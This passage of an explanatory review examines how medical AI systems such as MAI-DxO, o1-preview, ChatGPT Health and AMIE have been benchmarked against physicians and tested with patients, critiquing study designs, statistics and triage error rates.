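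The fourth turn costs another $300 because the test in turn 3 ended the first visit. An agent that suspected brucellosis when it heard about the cheese could have ordered the antibodies and cultures immediately and solved the case for $480. A vignette would have mentioned the cheese, so the reader would only have had to recall which disease it can carry. SDBench tests whether the agent thinks to ask. It ignores time, however, because the gatekeeper immediately reports the results of cultures that would take days to grow in a hospital.

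### Four comparisons with physicians

Microsoft's own entrant is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, a set of instructions that makes one language model act as a panel of doctors. The 2025 preprint reported 85.5% accuracy for it, compared with 19.9% for physicians. The final paper, which has the same title, appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. In it, MAI-DxO scored 83% on the NEJM cases, while physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The paper also covers more typical patients from an emergency department, on whom the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The exact figures are in a Russian report, Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*:

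| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases, physicians without references, 2025 (o3) | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
| NEJM cases, physicians without references, 2026 (GPT-5) | 83.2% | 22.3% | 3.7 |
| NEJM cases, physicians with references, 2026 (GPT-5) | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 |
| 325 emergency admissions, 2026 (GPT-5) | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 |

MAI-DxO's score hardly varies, so the ratio falls from 4.3 to 1.7 almost entirely because the physicians did better. A claim that a model is "four times as accurate as doctors" therefore depends as much on the doctors' working conditions as on the model.

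The 2025 physicians were 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not search the internet, because they might have found the published cases there, or consult colleagues or a language model. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. The 2026 group also included emergency physicians. Without references, the 2026 group scored about the same as the 2025 group, but using references raised its score by 14 points. If some physicians found the published case while searching, the references themselves added less than 14 points.

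The comparison also depends on which physicians take the test. The best physician in 2025 solved 41% of the cases, twice the average. On Radiology's Last Exam, the gap between board-certified radiologists and trainees was even larger.

Physicians also worked alone, while the 85.5% comes from a version of MAI-DxO in which several panels work on the same case and another panel picks the best of their diagnoses. A single panel scored 81.9%, so the later 83.2% isn't a decline. It would be fairer to compare several panels with several doctors. The physicians gave 764 diagnoses on 56 cases, or about 14 per case, so Microsoft could estimate how well a group of them would have done by pooling the answers it already has.

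Another mismatch in the 2025 comparison is that the physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the system's score covers all 304. The difference probably didn't help the system, because the models tended to do better on the newest cases.

### Whether the system saves money

Microsoft's claim that MAI-DxO costs a half to a third as much as the physicians, cited in the Chinese report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (凤凰网, 2026), is true only of the versions with a budget. Antipov reports that without one, MAI-DxO ordered $5,431 of tests and visits per case, more than the physicians' $4,725. With a stricter budget it spent $2,241 and scored 80.9%, and with the strictest it spent $1,303 and scored 79.6%. Compared with no budget, the strictest one cut the cost by three quarters and lowered accuracy by less than four points.

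The saving also depends on which physicians the system is compared with. Physicians in the 2025 study spent $2,963 per case, so $2,241 is a saving of 24%, compared with 53% when the 2026 physicians are the baseline. Unless Microsoft changed how it calculates prices, more than half of the apparent 53% saving comes from the 2026 physicians' higher spending.

### What the orchestrator adds

MAI-DxO gives one model five roles. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it after each finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" selects up to three tests that best distinguish between these diagnoses, and "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading one. "Dr. Stewardship" argues for cheaper tests. "Dr. Checklist" checks the test names and whether the reasoning is consistent. The panel then agrees on the next step.

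Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 scored 78.9% without the orchestrator and 83.2% with it, or about 13 more correct diagnoses in 304 cases. GPT-5 alone accounts for about 43 points of the 47-point lead over physicians with references, and the orchestrator for the other four. In the 2025 tests, a single panel raised o3's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%, but the gain was not statistically significant. The average gain across models was larger, at 11 points, because weaker models benefited more.

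For o3, the orchestrator's larger effect was on cost, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Part of this could be due to the comparison prompt, which contained an instruction to "ask for enough questions and tests" but nothing about cost, whereas one of the orchestrator's five roles is to save money. Testing o3 with a sentence about cost added to the comparison prompt would show how much of the saving requires a panel of roles.

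Nori and colleagues describe a case in which the panel helped. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitizer and solved the case for $795. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells a similar case from the *Science* paper, about a patient with weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone pursued a nerve disorder. With the orchestrator, it connected the symptoms to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, and confirmed scurvy with a vitamin C test. These cases show how the panel can help, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose them.

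Newer models do much better than older ones even without an orchestrator. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o solved 49.3% of the cases and o3 solved 78.6%. Some of that improvement must come from greater medical knowledge, but SDBench doesn't measure how much, because it doesn't score the questions separately from the diagnosis. GPT-4o also investigated less, spending $2,745 per case, about a third as much as o3. Nori and colleagues suggest that weaker models consider too few diseases and so never order the test that would have found the right one. In the 2026 tests, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best, according to 凤凰网 (ifeng.com). GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than both.

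Language models may still be weak at differential diagnosis, which means listing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor needs that list early on, when deciding what to ask. In an April 2026 *JAMA Network Open* study by Rao and colleagues, the models were accurate on final diagnoses but worse at generating the list (HealthDay, 2026). According to M3 Global Research, the study found that models tend to settle on one diagnosis too soon and concluded that they aren't ready to make clinical decisions by themselves.

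### OpenAI's o1 on real emergency cases

SDBench's gatekeeper answers from a case file edited for publication or adapted for the test. Brodeur and colleagues instead used the original records of emergency patients. Their paper, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, circulated as a preprint in 2024 and appeared in *Science* on 30 April 2026. It tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 (Angelo, 2026, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*).

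The emergency part of the study covers 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers graded diagnoses at three points between triage and hospital admission, as described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for attending physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

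The gap between 67% and 55% is about nine of the 76 patients. If the model correctly diagnosed 15 patients that the physicians got wrong, and the physicians correctly diagnosed six that the model got wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time between equally good diagnosticians. The result is therefore better evidence that o1-preview could keep up with attending physicians on these records than that it outperformed them.

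The study also tested the model on 143 cases from the same NEJM series that SDBench uses. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that the model consistently outperformed physicians across a range of tasks. But Brodeur and colleagues gave the model the case information in advance. In the emergency cases too, nurses and doctors had already questioned and examined the patient and chosen what to write down. TechSpot points out that the model received no images, sounds or nonverbal cues. The comparison physicians also had to rely on the records, so they couldn't use what they would normally notice at the bedside.

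The two *Science* papers therefore test different parts of diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues used real, untidy records, in which other people had already gathered the information. SDBench requires the model to gather it from a source that is always available and never gives confused answers.

### Whether the models remember the cases

The NEJM cases are behind a paywall, but they may still be in training data. In 2025 Microsoft tested for memorization by setting aside the 56 newest cases, most of which the journal had published after the models' training cutoffs. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older ones. It should have done worse on the newer cases if memory explained much of its score.

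This check loses its value as models get newer. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced the first results in June 2025, so all the cases in that test predate GPT-5.2's August 2025 training cutoff.

The emergency cases are better protected from leaking into models' training data. They come from MIMIC, which Hager and colleagues also used. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench* that researchers must complete training and accept a data use agreement before downloading them. MAI-DxO scored only three points lower on these cases than on the NEJM cases, which is further evidence that it didn't rely mainly on memory.

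### A patient who always answers

Simulated patients tend to be more forthcoming than real ones. SDBench's gatekeeper is even less realistic, because it answers in clinical terms and behaves more like a perfect medical record than a person. Nori and colleagues call it an "oracle". The man who drank hand sanitizer admitted it as soon as the panel asked. A real patient might have denied it, leaving the panel to decide whether to pay for the toxicology test anyway.

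Cooperative patients make the task easier for both sides, but physicians probably lose more from the text format. They are used to noticing when someone is pale, breathless or evasive and can't do so in a chat window, whereas a text-only model loses nothing. The gatekeeper's invented results may also be too tidy. It has access to the diagnosis and produces findings that fit it, but real tests also give false alarms and ambiguous results that a doctor has to recognise as misleading.

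### Generalists would refer these patients

A family doctor who can't explain a patient's symptoms is supposed to send the patient to someone who can. On SDBench, a doctor who recognised a blood disorder would still have to guess its name, and would get no credit for wanting to refer the patient to a haematologist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that generalists might refer complex cases, and ask whether a model should be compared with a single physician or a whole hospital team. Neither version of the study tested specialists.

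The result is still important. In a remote clinic with no specialist within reach, the realistic alternative is a generalist with a textbook, so 36% is a more relevant baseline there than the score of a Boston hospital team. But the result doesn't show that models diagnose rare diseases better than the doctors who normally treat them.

### Rare diseases and ordinary patients

In 2025, The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system was diagnosing rare diseases without having shown that it could recognise common ones. Microsoft's emergency cases, which involved more typical patients, partly answer this question. On these cases, the system's lead over the physicians shrank from 47 points to about 34, but it was still large.

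The physicians' accuracy of 46.8% in SDBench's emergency cases is suspiciously low. They were wrong 53% of the time, whereas *DxDirector*, a paper about another diagnostic system, puts the rate of misdiagnosis in clinical practice at close to 20%. The patients and the definition of an error may differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the simulation prevents doctors from working as well as they usually do. Some of their diagnoses may also have been correct but too vague to earn a 4 from the judge.

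Published cases are also unusual because someone reached each diagnosis and could explain it to readers. Results are much lower for patients whom doctors had struggled to diagnose for years. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* covers 90 such patients. Most fell ill as small children, and the median wait for an evaluation to end was 7.6 years. The better of two models, labelled LLM1, found the diagnosis in 13.3% of cases, while clinical review found it in 5.6%. The model again did better than people, but it still missed the diagnosis in most cases.

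All the NEJM patients in SDBench are ill, so these cases, like the RSNA's chest X-rays, can't measure false alarms. Microsoft could test for false alarms by adding patients with no serious illness and counting how often a model orders invasive tests for them. KSL reports that Microsoft plans to try the system next on patients in the emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess.

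## What happens when patients and clinicians use the models

A model can be accurate without helping the people who use it, and it can help them without improving anyone's health. In the warfarin question, for example, a model may be able to answer that the woman's antibiotic strengthens warfarin, but it can warn her only if she mentions the antibiotic. She may then misunderstand the warning or ignore it. Even if she acts on it, she may end up no healthier than she would have been without the warning, because her pharmacist would have phoned the next day anyway. Tests of the model alone measure only whether it can answer correctly. Studies of people working through invented scenarios also show whether they get the advice and understand it. To measure the effect on health, researchers have to follow real patients who use the model and compare them with others who didn't use it.

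### The Oxford study of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study that a team at Oxford ran with 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage). For each scenario, participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each had to consult one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

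| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated participants using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

Participants who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

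Information got lost in both directions. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, well below their results with the full scenario, because users often left out important facts. In the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, 16 users began with an incomplete description, and only seven of them added more symptoms later. Users then missed much of what the models told them. Fewer than 34.5% of users named a relevant condition, so at most about half of the conversations in which the model mentioned one led to a correct answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were right, and users had to choose among them without medical knowledge. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other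 got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The 60-point gap in naming conditions probably overstates the difference. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. The comparison is fairer for the course of action, because everyone gave one answer. That gap was about 13 points and was not statistically significant for Llama 3. The models' own advice about where to seek care was wrong 44% of the time, so better communication alone would not have made it safe.

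The participants were also healthy people reading a text. Someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully, or might panic and leave more out. All three models are now old. In OpenAI's June 2026 comparison of written replies, GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs and failed to ask for needed context less often than older models or physicians did. But the comparison doesn't show whether users answer the model's questions or follow its advice.

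Asking patients questions in a fixed order may help the models get the missing facts. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes SymptomAI, a randomized study of 13,917 people. Systems that interviewed the user systematically before suggesting a diagnosis did better than systems that let the user lead. Their lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, although clinicians would normally ask their own questions.

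Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants, to see whether simulation could replace human testing. The simulated users did better than the real ones and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or none did. A regression slope of 1 would mean that simulated scores predicted human scores point for point. The slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions and between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the course of action. The positive slopes may reflect a weak link, but the intervals are wide because each slope is based on ten scenarios. K-Bench, the mental health benchmark, also uses GPT-4o to play its patients, so its scores need the same check against real users.

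### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began a three-day test of it, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The service was then running on GPT-5 mini. They tested the product alone, without patients.

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned a friend's or relative's opinion, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose among staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one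 within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

In the result that made the news, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), rating them as less urgent than they were. All 64 responses came from four vignettes about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Some of these responses described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but then said it didn't prove respiratory failure.

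ChatGPT Health did much better on four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), directing the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling the two sets of cases would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many real emergencies the product misses, because the cases weren't sampled from a population of patients. The test does show that ChatGPT Health could fail repeatedly on emergencies whose danger lies in how the illness is developing.

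For patients who could have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses, usually a scheduled visit to a doctor and never the emergency department. In borderline cases, where physicians accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency, only three of 480 responses were less urgent than the physicians considered safe. A friend's or relative's opinion affected the advice more in these cases, raising the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues stress that most changes were towards less urgent care, but this was true of only 21 of the 40 changes.

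ChatGPT Health also responded inconsistently to suicidal thoughts. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses when it received only his symptoms. When the vignette also included normal laboratory results, which are irrelevant to suicide risk, the banner never appeared. Only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts triggered the banner at all.

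### Objections and retests

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue instead that tidy vignettes make the test easier, because real users leave out symptoms. Users in the Oxford transcripts did leave out symptoms, though some of them supplied more facts as the conversation went on.

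In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the test's format matters. They gave the 60 vignettes to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One version kept the original prompt, which requires a letter from A to D and forbids questions. They also rewrote each vignette as a patient might type it, and asked for either a free-text answer or a single letter. Two model judges converted the free-text answers into letters, and the table gives both counts where the judges disagreed.

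| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, errors in 16 responses | Six models, original prompt, errors in 12 | Patient's wording, free answer, errors in 12 | Patient's wording, one letter, errors in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 | 0 | 6 or 9 | 0 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 | 0 | 4 or 5 | 0 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
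| **Under-triage rate** | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The last two columns come from identical patient messages, yet one rate is more than twice the other. All the free answers that counted as errors told the patient to see a doctor the same day, often adding when to go to the emergency department instead. The scale has no same-day level, so the judges chose "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free answers made the next step depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A test that ends after one message can't show what the model would have advised with that information. A physician reviewed 23 of the free answers and considered 20 safe.

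These results show that the 52% is not a general failure rate for language models, but they don't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, the six models sent every asthma patient with test results to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health, given the same format, failed to do so in 13 of 16 responses, so the format can't fully explain its failures. The six models may be stronger than GPT-5 mini. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

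The symptoms-only asthma case is harder to judge because experts disagree about the right answer. Three physicians in the original study classed it as an emergency, while the physician who reviewed the free answers did not. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also withdrew their earlier suggestion that natural conversation corrects the models' triage errors. They had based it on three models that scored between 0% and 24% on an asthma case when they had to answer with a letter, and 100% when they could answer freely. But on the original vignettes, free answers to patient-style messages scored slightly worse than the original prompt.

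In other tests, the results depend strongly on which emergencies are included. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* reports that models recognised 98% to 100% of emergencies and that 88% of their errors overstated the urgency, but it included only two emergency cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in four of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven.

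A model's stated confidence doesn't seem to help users spot these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all ratings, so the label carried almost no information about whether a rating was correct.

### How 99% accuracy can hide missed emergencies

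Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have an emergency. System A misses ten of them and makes no other errors, so its accuracy is 99%. A program that told all 1,000 patients they had no emergency would be 98% accurate. System B catches 19 of the 20 emergencies but sends 49 other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
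| False alarms | 0 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 95% |
| Sensitivity (share of emergencies caught) | 50% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 95% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of patients without the condition whom the system classifies correctly. McKinney and colleagues recommend it for rare conditions, because plain accuracy then depends almost entirely on the patients who don't have the condition.

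Which system is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as *r* false alarms, A's errors add up to 10*r* and B's to *r* + 49, so B is better whenever *r* is above 5.4. B would therefore score better under the seven-to-one weights of the MedSafe-Dx leaderboard.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure in real clinics because emergencies are rare. If 20 of 1,000 patients in a study had emergencies, a sensitivity of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points. Vignette tests can include as many emergencies as researchers want, but they can't measure how patients respond to the advice.

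### NOHARM

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOHARM, a benchmark that scores a model's whole plan for a patient rather than only the level of urgency it chooses. The 100 cases are based on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question about a patient. Each case has ten variants with changed details that shouldn't affect the advice.

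The rubrics list 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

The main analysis, with results from 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Clinicians are less likely to notice omissions, because a plan that lacks an essential test can look as sensible as a complete one.

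For comparison, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst system avoided about a third of that risk, and the best more than nine tenths. Wu and colleagues rightly point out that having no advice is also dangerous. But doing nothing is a weak baseline, since the doctor who asked the question would usually act while waiting for the specialist.

No patient received the advice, so these are rates of potential harm. They apply to a reader who does everything the model recommends and nothing else. The grading model often counts a step as missing if the plan only implies it. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. By contrast, requiring all three physicians to agree lowers the count of severe errors.

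### Doctors working with a model

In an early randomized trial published in 2024, Goh and colleagues had physicians diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Bean and colleagues write that, in this line of research, physicians with a model diagnosed only marginally better than those without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

Wu and colleagues found a clearer benefit with a newer model and a different task. They asked 101 generalist physicians to write management plans for six NOHARM cases each. For two cases the physicians could use only conventional resources, for two they had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything. The physicians scored higher when they had GPT-5.4 or could use anything than when they had only conventional resources. Every physician worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between physicians can't explain the result.

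The physicians still scored lower than leading models working alone. When they used a model, they exchanged only 1.8 rounds of messages with it on average, and they left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the model's. Physicians who used AI outscored those who didn't by a wider margin than in the randomized comparison, but this is weaker evidence because the physicians chose whether to use it.

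The scoring may also exaggerate how useful the help would be in a clinic. NOHARM gives higher scores to more complete plans, and a model can easily supply a long list of items. A doctor who leaves out an item may have forgotten it or may have judged that this patient didn't need it. The trial measured the quality of written plans, so it can't show whether patients would have recovered faster.

### Penda Health and the clinics in Kenya

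*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a model during real visits at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, was built on GPT-4o. It checked the clinician's notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult.

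This is better evidence of usefulness than a vignette study can provide, because the clinicians were treating their own patients and the study had a comparison group. But the reductions are relative, so about 84 of every 100 diagnostic errors remained. The reviewers also judged the care from the notes. If the warnings prompted clinicians to write down more of what they had done, some of the reduction could reflect fuller notes rather than better care. OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped run the study.

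Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. The tool may still have affected health. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a useful tool can change the average outcome only slightly. If 4% of patients still felt ill at follow-up, a study would need about 22,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3.5%.

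A 2026 study by Agweyu and colleagues examined the safety of a similar system in 16 Kenyan clinics. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters. If both figures cover the same encounters, some advice followed the guidelines and was still harmful. Clinicians reviewed the harmful advice but fully or partly adopted it in 59% of these encounters, or about 46 of every 1,000 encounters overall. Follow-up found no resulting injuries.

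### AMIE and other systems in live care

AMIE, a conversational system from Google, takes a patient's history by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the study and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Patients talked to it up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and their doctors received the conversation and a summary.

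A physician watched every conversation and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger. None of the 100 had to be stopped, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The supervisors stepped in with a comment three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. Patients were highly satisfied, and their attitudes to AI improved.

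Eight weeks later, three physicians reviewed the patients' charts to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven candidates included that diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The diagnosis was among the first three candidates for 75% of them and first for 56%. These are good results for a system that couldn't examine patients or order tests.

The figures may be somewhat too high, because the doctors had been sent AMIE's suggestions before they made their own diagnoses. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may have influenced the answer it was later scored against. Its accuracy was slightly higher for those patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, though it was high for both groups. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, doctors said they hadn't had time to read the material, so some of them can't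 have been influenced.

Evaluators who didn't know which diagnoses came from AMIE and which from the doctors' notes rated them about equally. They found no significant difference in the safety or appropriateness of the treatment plans, but judged the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of seeing the patient and, in many cases, reading AMIE's conversation first. But notes written during a busy clinic may not include everything a doctor considered.

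The study was not designed to test AMIE on emergencies. Clinic staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care, and the researchers also excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone who could only use a phone. These precautions were sensible for a first trial, but they mean the results don't show how AMIE would handle the patients who are most important to recognise in triage. The study also had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care.

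Sivanathan and colleagues make a similar criticism of a study of an autonomous telemedicine system. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters, but this figure covers only cases in which the system was sufficiently confident. In the others, the rate was 87.0%. The criticism is fair if someone quotes 96.3% as the accuracy for all patients. But the confidence threshold is useful in practice if a clinician takes over the uncertain cases, since it removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the right one. The study also favoured encounters about a single, fairly clear problem, and a threshold cannot make up for leaving out the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

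### Did benchmark rank predict the results?

The Oxford study allows the most direct check, because participants used three different models. A different model came first on each of these measures:

| | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when working alone | 99.2% | 94.7% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned one in conversation with a user | 67.0% | 65.7% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions per user's answer (95% interval) | 0.39–0.50 | 0.42–0.54 | 0.34–0.43 |

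The differences between the models in conversation are within the margin of error, and three models are too few to establish a correlation, so Bean and colleagues also compared results by scenario. They tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

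Model rankings can change with the test, even when no users are involved. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let the six models answer patient-style messages freely, GPT-5.3 Instant had the lowest accuracy, 74.2%. When they asked for a single letter, its accuracy rose to 86.7%, the second highest. The clinical search tools did better than the general models on NOHARM but worse in the June 2026 *Nature Medicine* study.

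The studies of AMIE and AI Consult each tested one system, so they can't show whether a higher-ranked model would have helped more. AMIE's earlier results partly held up in the clinic. It had matched or beaten primary care doctors in consultations with actors, and with real patients its diagnoses were rated about as good as the doctors', but its treatment plans were less practical. To test whether benchmark scores predict benefits to patients, researchers would have to run several models with different scores in the same clinics. Such trials would be expensive, and even single-system trials are rare. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, only 19 of which were randomized trials with real-world data.
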